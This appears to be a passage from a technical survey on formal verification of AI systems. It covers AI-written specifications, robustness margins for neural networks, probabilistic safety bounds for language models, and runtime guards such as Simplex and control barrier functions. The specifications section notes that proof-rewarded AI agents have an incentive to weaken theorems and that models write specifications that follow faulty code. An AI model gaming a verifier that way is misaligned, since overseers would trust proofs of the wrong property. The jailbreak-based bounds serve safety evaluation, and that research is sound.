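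Specifications also matter more as proofs become easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of the company Runtime Verification, says that with AI doing much of the proof work, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. For a queue that several parts of a program use at once, someone must decide which property matters: that items leave in the order they arrived, that no part of the program can block the others, or that memory stays intact. They must also decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory. An AI prover can start only after those choices, and a valid proof of the wrong property is useless.

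Ammann (2026) makes the same prediction on a larger scale in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. As AI produces more of the proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people must understand and audit these. The programme is therefore paying for tools that help people write specifications and find hidden assumptions in them.

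### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

AI systems can write specifications as well as proofs. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning*, report verification success rates of 83–95% for formal annotations that three language models wrote for C programs. These rates offer limited reassurance, because a verifier checks only whether a program satisfies its specification, and every program satisfies a specification that accepts any result.

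Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods, nearly all written by language models, that a verifier had accepted. They found that 22.7% placed no condition on the method's result. They checked the rest against correct results and deliberately altered ones. Only 35.6% of all the accepted specifications allowed most of the correct results and rejected most of the wrong ones.

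One accepted specification, for a method that swaps upper and lower case, required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a method that turned "b" into "Q" would have passed. The specification also excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The overall percentage is approximate because the automatic measure agreed with two human experts on only 67 of 100 specifications. Some of the models also dated from 2024.

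Agarwal and colleagues asked newer models to turn the descriptions of 581 programming competition problems into formal specifications, with access to a verifier and a few sample tests. A specification counted as correct if it gave the right verdict on every hidden test, including inputs that human competitors had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, two other leading models on 51–58%, and three open models on 21–26%. A specification can pass every test and still be wrong, so some of those counted as correct may not be.

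Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex's programs for 187 problems that it had specified incorrectly, and 153 of those programs were correct.

An AI system often sees both a description of what people want and a program that may not do it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs and their written requirements, without saying that the code was wrong. Each model produced a specification that matched the requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. Across the three models, 185 specifications let a faulty program pass. Of these, 111 followed the faulty code instead of the requirement, and the other 74 were merely too weak.

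One of the correct programs shows why a model may base its specification on the code. The program counts the cells in a diamond pattern of size n with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier proved it immediately. When it was also given the problem's description, it defined the pattern by how it grows from one size to the next. This definition was closer to the request, but the verifier could not prove that it agreed with the formula. Because a specification copied from the code repeats what the code does, it is easy to prove but can't reveal a mistake in the code.

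Wang and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and newer models may do better, but greater ability did not help much within the study. GPT-5.5 let fewer faulty programs pass than the other two models. It matched the requirement only slightly more often, though many of its specifications were too complicated to classify. Repeated attempts with feedback from the verifier raised the average success rate only from 25% to 29%.

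Mathematical statements have the same problem. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems deliberately false reasoning steps to translate into formal language. One step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the right answer is 45. As Tolmach and Klaus explain, one system translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies the condition 3^x = 5, so the formal statement is trivially true and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. Among the systems trained specially for such translation, those better at translating correct reasoning were also more likely to silently correct errors. Tolmach and Klaus add that an AI agent whose reward depends on finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem.

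### Ways to narrow the gap

Ammann first replies to the critics that designers need not specify everything people value. They can list the states a system must avoid in its particular setting and specify separately what it should achieve. For an electrical grid, the states to avoid might be voltages and frequencies outside fixed limits. This narrows the specification gap because designers have less to specify, but the specification still permits any harm that nobody listed.

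Designers can also leave the hard judgement to people. Steve Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, explained that under his proposal for safe DNA synthesis machines, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make nothing else. This requires no formal definition of dangerous DNA, and whether a sequence is on the list is easy to specify and check. The proof would not show whether the board had chosen well, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence.

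Another reply is that a formal specification is at least explicit, so different people can audit it. Ammann contrasts this with training a language model on written principles, where it is unclear how the principles affect what the model does. Auditing helps, but auditors can miss errors. The reviewers in Lahiri's example read the faulty specification and still called it strong, and in the same evaluation automated checks found several other errors that people had missed. Auditors may also disagree about what a specification should say. Specifications contain choices about acceptable risk, and ARIA's thesis treats how the people affected should make those choices as an open problem.

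The most practical reply is to use AI to search for counterexamples, because people judge examples better than formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. If a user requests the elements that two lists share, the tool might prompt the user to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A "no" means that repeats don't count. In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it. Misu and colleagues found that coding agents also wrote better specifications when told which correct results their drafts rejected and which wrong ones they allowed.

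These results come from short, self-contained programs, and the search can miss errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed its own specifications in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, it approved 49 of 191 that were wrong. Krentsel and colleagues warn that adding more AI reviewers may not help if they all work from the same incomplete documents. Someone also has to recognise a counterexample as bad behaviour. Anyone can see that an empty list is the wrong answer to a sorting problem, but people may disagree about whether a conversation was manipulative. The method therefore works best for properties that were already fairly easy to state.

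These replies all address the specification gap, but none shows that the model of the surroundings is accurate. Krentsel and colleagues propose narrowing both gaps by watching the system after its release and revising the requirements or the model whenever people reject the system's behaviour. They would release the system gradually and isolate it from anything valuable, so that early failures do little damage. This approach suits a database, which its owners can restore from a backup. It is much less suitable where the first failure could be irreversible, because the missing requirement would be added only after the harm was done.

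## Proving safety margins around particular inputs

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but a photograph of a pedestrian surely still shows one if every pixel becomes very slightly lighter or darker. Much of the work on verifying neural networks relies on this idea. Researchers take a photograph that a network classifies correctly and try to prove that no small change to it alters the network's answer. The property is worth proving because networks often lack it. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers give wrong answers.

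### What a margin is

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and let A be the set of acceptable outputs. The network has a local safety margin of ε at x if:

f(x′) is in A for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

Under the most common measure of distance, the maximum norm (L∞), each number in the input may change by up to ε, regardless of the others. Colour values in an image run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each value move by two levels. Under Euclidean distance, the squares of the changes may add up to at most ε², so a large change in one pixel leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

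An image classifier scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. To prove a margin around an input, a verifier has to show that the correct class scores higher than every other class for all changes to the input up to size ε. It can also search for the largest ε at which the proof still succeeds, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does for transformers.

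### One small network, three methods

A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, is enough to show how the main methods work:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- y = h2 − h1

At x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, h1 is 0.5, h2 is 1.5 and the output y is 1.0. Suppose outputs above 0.7 are acceptable and ε is 0.1. Then x1 ranges from 0.9 to 1.1 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6, and the verifier must show that y stays above 0.7 throughout this box.

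Interval propagation is the range calculation that was too loose for the earlier toy network. Here x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and x1 + x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs pass them on unchanged. The output y therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. This range is again correct but too wide, because y could fall to 0.6 only if x1 were 0.9 in one unit and 1.1 in the other. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to run several incomplete methods in parallel and keep only the overlap of their ranges. Each range contains every possible output, so the overlap does too.

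A verifier can avoid the problem by carrying formulas forward instead of ranges. With both ReLUs on, y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. Since x2 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, y lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which proves the margin.

The proof gets harder at ε = 0.3, where x1 runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8. The difference x1 − x2 then ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, so h1 is on for some inputs and off for others, and no single linear formula describes it. Interval arithmetic shows only that y lies between −0.2 and 2.1.

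Linear relaxation, the basis of a family of methods called CROWN, traps such a ReLU between two straight lines. Write z for x1 − x2. Between z = −0.1 and z = 1.1, max(0, z) never rises above the line that joins its end points, which is (11/12)(z + 0.1). Putting this line in place of h1 gives a lower bound for the output:

y ≥ (1/12)·x1 + (23/12)·x2 − 11/120

The right-hand side reaches its minimum of 0.35 at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2. For the upper bound on y, the verifier needs a line below max(0, z), and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. Choosing α = 0 gives y ≤ 2.1, while α = 1 gives y ≤ 1.6. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

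If the specification requires y to be at least 0.4, the bound of 0.35 just misses it. The last method splits the undecided ReLU into its two cases:

1. If x1 is at least x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and y = 2·x2, which is at least 0.4.
2. If x1 is less than x2, then h1 = 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9.

So y is at least 0.4 in every case. It equals 0.4 when x2 = 0.2, so no method can prove a better bound.

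| Method | Range of y at ε = 0.1 | Range of y at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.35 to 1.6 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Branch-and-bound combines the last two methods to handle the many undecided ReLUs in larger networks. The verifier splits one ReLU into cases, calculates linear bounds for each, drops the cases it has proved and splits the others again. It stops when no case remains or when it finds an input that violates the specification. If the network has few inputs, the verifier can divide the box of inputs instead. Because verification is NP-complete, the number of cases can grow exponentially, so much research aims to discard cases early. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a technique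 called Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of each case that are already proved safe. On one set of control problems, it cut the running time by more than half.

### Bounds from slopes and from noise

Another approach is to limit how steeply the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing every input by at most δ never changes the output by more than Lδ. If the output at x is a distance m inside the acceptable range, the network has a margin of at least m/L around x.

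In the small network, moving both inputs by δ changes x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 by at most 2δ each. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so y changes by at most 4δ and L = 4 is valid. Since y starts at 1.0 and must stay at or above 0.4, L = 4 guarantees a margin of 0.6/4 = 0.15. Checking every on-off pattern of the ReLUs shows that L = 2 is also valid, which gives the true margin of 0.3. Calculating L layer by layer is quick, but the errors multiply. If each of ten layers overstates the slope by a factor of 2, the final margin is 1,024 times too small.

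For a single linear layer, the safety margin can be calculated exactly. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for the last layer of a simplified language model, which scores each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The margin is the smallest value, over all rival tokens, of the winner's lead divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' weights. The winner stays the same if each number entering the last layer changes by less than this margin. This is a much weaker guarantee than one that covers changes to the text.

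Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's weights. It turns the original classifier into a new one, which makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the original network returns class A for a noisy copy of x with probability at least p, where p is more than ½. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then returns A for every image within this Euclidean distance of x:

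R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than t standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Moving x by a distance d moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by d, and the formula follows from how much the old and new clouds overlap. The probability of class A drops most for a network that returns A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move and another class on the other side. For that network, the probability drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which reaches ½ exactly when d = R.

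With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a change of this size spread evenly over the image would move each value by fewer than 3 of the 255 levels.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the verifier estimates it from a sample of noisy copies, which makes the certificate statistical. If the network returns A for all 1,000 copies in a sample, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is 0.62. If it returns A for all 100,000 copies in a larger sample, R rises to 0.95, so a hundred times as much sampling increases the radius by about half.

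The randomness here comes from noise that the verifier adds, so a valid certificate covers every image within R, including the one an attacker would choose, unlike a statistical guarantee about typical inputs. But at this confidence level up to one certificate in a thousand may be false, and someone who can try many images may find a false one. The deployed classifier also has to run the network many times for each answer, and the network must classify noisy images well. Because the method only needs to run the network, it suits models that are too large for the other methods. *CertMoE* (2026), for instance, applies smoothing to mixture-of-experts language models.

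### What the tools can prove

The standard early test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers trained 45 small networks to replace a table of about two gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the position, heading and speed of the two aircraft. Each of the five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. In 2017 Katz and colleagues tested these networks with Reluplex, which adapts a standard method for linear inequalities so that it splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. One property they tested was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.

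Ten such properties give 186 combinations of network and property to check. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools have now settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

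The competition has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on computers of equal cost and award 10 points for a right answer, nothing for no answer and −150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, won in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main group, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, while the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months by having the AI system Claude Code write the program.

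More than a third of the settled problems ended in a counterexample, and the people who proposed the problems often removed the easy ones, so a 94% success rate does not mean that networks have margins around 94% of their inputs. A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves a margin. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, measured it for six networks trained to have provable margins, running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network for up to 1,000 seconds each. The table gives four of the results. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

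| Images | ε | Network | Correct | Correct, with proved margin | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide network classified more images correctly than the standard one, but the verifier proved margins for fewer of them. The verifier also ran out of time more than twice as often on the wide network, so that network may have just as many margins. The network trained for ε = 8/255 has larger margins but makes far more mistakes on unaltered photographs. Dolcetti and colleagues note that this loss of accuracy limits the practical use of such training.

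High accuracy does not imply that a network has any safety margin. One benchmark uses three traffic-sign recognition networks whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1. Two of them classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 proposed margins, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 problems for this network, though some of them allow changes to only one pixel. Memory is a practical limit at this scale. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that the usual verification programs need to fit all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. The paper adapts techniques from training large models to spread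 this data over several processors.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and linear functions bound such products loosely. The competition includes two transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 margins, all for images on which a simpler method had failed.

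Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but this is weak evidence. The organisers mark a "proved" answer as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had removed the images for which a search easily found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

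A small change is hard to define for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting every word may preserve it. Verifiers usually work instead with the lists of numbers that represent words or sentences inside a model.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved safety margins for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 text samples, they certified that the model's choice of next token would not change if each of the numbers representing a token varied by up to 0.002. However, 0.002 is only about 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so the certificate does not cover replacing even one word.

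The certificate is also not quite a proof, because one part of the error is estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor of 2. In tests with a smaller factor, two certificates were false. A fully proved bound on this error is available but looser. The result is still an advance, since nobody seems to have reported such a certificate for a whole model of this size before, but today's leading language models are thousands of times larger.

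A competition benchmark called safeNLP is meant to cover real changes of wording. Its networks classify sentences, for example to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. For each sentence, its creators generated misspelt and reworded versions, used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier must show that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs cover only the small network. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces.

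Other researchers fix the prompt and bound the chance of a bad response. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Their tool builds a tree of possible responses:

1. It takes the most probable unfinished response and asks the model for the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
2. When a response is complete, a checking program classifies it as acceptable or not.
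3. At any moment, the chance of an acceptable response is at least the total probability of those found acceptable, and at most 1 minus the total probability of those found unacceptable.

If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.62 and the unacceptable ones 0.05, the true chance of an acceptable response lies between 0.62 and 0.95. These bounds are sound however early the search stops, because they allow for the remaining 0.33 being entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and checked for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic language. It identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random samples.

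This is a guarantee about a large model, but it covers only one prompt at a time, and changing one word of the prompt requires a new calculation. The number of possible responses also grows exponentially with their length. The guarantee relies on the checking program's definition of an acceptable response, including any mistakes in it. To make broader claims, Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random from a chosen collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they considered were risky for every model and task.

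So far such methods have been better at showing danger than safety. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model towards harmful responses and calculates a lower bound on their probability. A high lower bound proves that a prompt is dangerous, but a low one doesn't prove that it is safe, since the true probability may be much higher. *Lumos* (2025) calculates both lower and upper bounds, using 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks (a kind of adversarial prompt) for each request. For one request to a model with 3 billion parameters, the bounds on the chance of a safe response were 4% and 95%.

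### From a margin to safety

A proven safety margin applies only to one input and the inputs near it. Concluding from it that the whole network is safe requires at least three more assumptions, none of which the proof establishes.

Using certified accuracy to judge a network's safety assumes that the test images represent the images the network will meet. A certified accuracy of 66% means that the verifier proved margins around 66% of a particular set of photographs. A car's camera will almost never record any of those photographs again, or anything within 2/255 of one, and there are far too many possible images to prove margins around them all. If the verifier were fast enough, a car could run it on each new image. But the proof would show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct, because nobody has labelled the new image.

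Another assumption is that the chosen distance matches the changes that occur in practice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel, or casting a shadow across it, alters many values by far more than two levels. In the more realistic MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves slightly in an indoor scene. The leading tools proved 93 of its 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and tests whether a classifier recognises them all. Six tools proved 64 of its 72 problems and refuted the rest. This property is more useful, but the proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can generate.

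The margin also depends on a label that people assume is right for the whole region, and that assumption can be false. Suppose the small network controls a robot, x2 is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, and the robot drives on whenever y is at least 0.4. At the centre, the obstacle is 0.5 metres away and driving on is correct. The proof for ε = 0.3 shows that the robot drives on at every distance from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. If it should stop when the obstacle is closer than 0.3 metres, the same proof shows that it will fail to stop at distances from 0.2 metres up to 0.3.

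Real networks can keep an answer after it has become wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered pictures of handwritten digits by amounts within the networks' proved margins. People saw a different digit, but the network provably kept its old answer. The researchers also found that training networks to resist small changes made this mistake more common. Large margins make such mistakes unavoidable. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no network can have a margin of 0.5 around both a 1 and a 7 and still tell them apart.

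A larger margin is not always better, because the right size depends on how far each input can change before its correct answer changes, and nobody can specify that distance for images. Where people can see that a change is harmless, such as a shift of two brightness levels, a proven margin still rules out one kind of attack completely, which no amount of testing can do.

### Controllers with few inputs

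These objections are much weaker when a network has only a few inputs and each is a physical quantity. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 64 steps gives about a billion boxes, and a verifier needs far fewer because it can use large boxes wherever the bounds are good enough. People can also state the right answer for a whole region directly, as in the property about a distant, slower aircraft, without assuming that the right answer at some central point applies throughout the region.

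If a sensor is never wrong by more than ε, a margin of ε around the measured value guarantees an acceptable output for the true value. For the small network, an error of up to 0.1 in each input leaves the output between 0.8 and 1.2.

Some benchmarks go further and cover every state of a system within fixed limits. One, called cersyve, pairs a controller with a second network that marks some states as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the controller's next move from a marked state always leads to another marked state. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state obeys the rule forever, by the same kind of step-by-step argument as in the proof of the sorting program. The systems have between two and six state variables. The best tools proved six of the 12 problems and refuted the other six. In a similar benchmark on keeping a simplified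 drone stable, two tools proved 68 of 80 problems and refuted the other 12.

Engineers sometimes reduce a problem with images to one with few inputs. In one benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. The benchmark's creators attached a second network that draws the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network therefore has four inputs instead of one for every pixel. Nine tools settled all 60 of the benchmark's problems, 59 of them with proofs. The proofs apply to a real aircraft only to the extent that the drawn views match what its camera records.

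## Putting a proved guard around an unproved component

No current method can prove that a large network driving a car from camera images will always drive safely. Engineers can still place a guard between the network and the car's controls. A guard is a simple, checked mechanism that blocks or replaces a learned component's action. In the car, the guard passes on the network's commands as long as the car could still stop in time, and otherwise hands control to a backup controller that only brakes. The proof covers the guard, the backup controller and a model of the car. It assumes nothing about the network's commands, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

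### Recoverable states

A guard that checked only whether the next action would cause a collision would intervene too late. A car 3 metres from a wall and heading for it at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) won't hit it in the next tenth of a second, but no brakes could stop the car in time.

The guard needs a stricter test. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, taking over in that state, would keep the system safe from then on. The guard passes on an action only if nothing unsafe can happen before the next check and every state the system could be in by then is recoverable. Otherwise the backup controller acts. An induction over the checks shows that the system always stays safe:

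1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at one check. If the guard passes on the proposed action, the state at the next check is recoverable, because the guard tested exactly that. If the backup controller acts instead, the next state is also recoverable, because the backup controller can simply carry on.
3. The system is therefore in a recoverable state at every check, and nothing unsafe happens in between.

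Suppose the car is approaching a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can always slow it by at least b = 5 m/s², it can never accelerate by more than a = 3 m/s², and the guard checks every T = 0.1 seconds. A car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a state is recoverable if the gap is at least that long. In the worst case, the network accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The guard must therefore hand over unless the gap is at least

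vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

At 20 m/s, the car travels 2.0 metres before the next check and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The guard must hand over once the gap falls below about 43.2 metres. If the gap is 45 metres and the network does accelerate, this happens:

| Moment | Gap | Speed | Gap needed | Who controls the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 45.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 43.2 m | Network |
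| Second check, 0.1 s later | 43.0 m | 20.3 m/s | 44.5 m | Backup controller |
| About 4 s later | 1.8 m | 0 | – | Car has stopped |

If the guard checked only once a second, it would have to hand over at 74.4 metres. A guard that receives the exact command can hand over later. If the network's command is to hold speed for the next tenth of a second, 42.0 metres is enough. The proof assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², so it does not apply on ice.

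### Simplex and its black-box version

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. They started using it with neural networks more recently.

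In the original version, the designers must prove beforehand that the backup controller works and find the states from which it can recover. For a braking car this takes one formula. For systems whose equations are not linear, there is no direct method, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, point out. Their version replaces that proof with a check during operation:

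1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. A decision module tests whether the plan is permanently safe. It simulates the plan or, if the model includes uncertainty, calculates all the states that could result.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the test takes too long, the stored plan stays.
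5. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

The stored plan is safe at the start, and only another safe plan can replace it. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. The proof still depends on a correct decision module, an accurate model of the system and a safe initial plan.

A decision module that rejected every plan would also be safe, but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that the main controller keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: its commands are always recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

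They tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters that start around a circle and all fly towards its centre. The backup controller used neural networks from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, whose designers had mainly analysed it for encounters between two aircraft. The fighters had to stay at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with black-box Simplex |
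|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. The guard intervened only as much as needed to maintain the required separation.

The check takes a lot of computation. A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system makes a decision every two seconds. In those two seconds, one processor could simulate 110 seconds ahead for a single aircraft, but only about seven seconds ahead for 15 aircraft. If the check runs out of time, the aircraft stay safe by following the stored plan, but they may abandon their intended routes.

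### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Some actions it tries may be dangerous, so a guard is useful during training as well as afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a method that automatically generates such a guard, called a shield. The designer supplies a simplified model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of steps. One such specification, from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that the system never chooses a certain action in three consecutive states.

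A program can find the recoverable states by elimination. For example, a robot might use one unit of charge per step, whether it moves or waits, and be required never to run out of charge away from its charger. The program first removes every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge. It then removes every state from which all actions lead to a removed state, such as having one unit of charge two steps from the charger. It repeats this second step until it finds no more states to remove. In the remaining states, the robot has at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger.

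When the robot has five units of charge and four steps to go, the shield blocks it from moving away, which would leave it with four units and five steps to go. The robot can still choose to wait or move closer, whereas a Simplex system would hand over to one fixed backup controller.

The shield depends on the specification and the model of the environment, but not on how the learner works. In the experiments from 2017, shielded learners always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases shielding improved their learning. The main restriction is the size of the model. A model with ten quantities, each with 100 possible levels, has 10^20 states, although good algorithms handle many of them together.

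### Barrier certificates

Position and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list every state. A barrier certificate is a function h that assigns a number to each state x and meets three conditions:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every state in which the system may start.
2. h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Whenever h(x) ≥ 0, the rate at which h changes is at least −γ·h(x), where γ is a fixed positive number.

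The third condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. After t seconds, h is at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which is never negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The proof only requires checking a condition on each state, not calculating where the system will go.

If a controller can choose between actions, the third condition must hold for at least one permitted action in each state. The function is then called a control barrier function, and the guard restricts the controller to actions that satisfy the condition.

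For the braking car, h can be the gap minus v²/10, which is the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the car accelerates at u, then h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/5). Full braking makes this rate zero, so a permitted action always exists. With γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s this gives:

| Gap | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | 3 m/s² (no restriction) |
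| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex guard does not override the network until 43.2 metres, when it brakes fully. The barrier function starts to limit the network much earlier but more gently. Increasing γ to 2 would delay the first restriction until 56 metres. These figures assume that the guard acts continuously, and a real one would need extra distance to allow for the time between checks.

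### A flight test

Finding a formula for a suitable h is hard for an aircraft, because its controls have limits and its motion involves many variables. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute h by simulation instead. Their guard repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current state. It sets h to the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre or at its end. If h is not negative, the manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, so the aircraft can recover from its current state.

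The guard then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The backup's share is e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant. Far from any limit, this share is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At h = 0 the backup has full control.

In September 2024 the researchers tested the guard on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in five flights with 14 test scenarios. A human pilot tried to break the limits. A human is a fair substitute for a neural network because the guard treats commands the same way whatever their source. In one test, the guard kept the altitude between the limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, though the pilot pushed against both. It also kept the aircraft out of a forbidden area that the pilot repeatedly turned towards.

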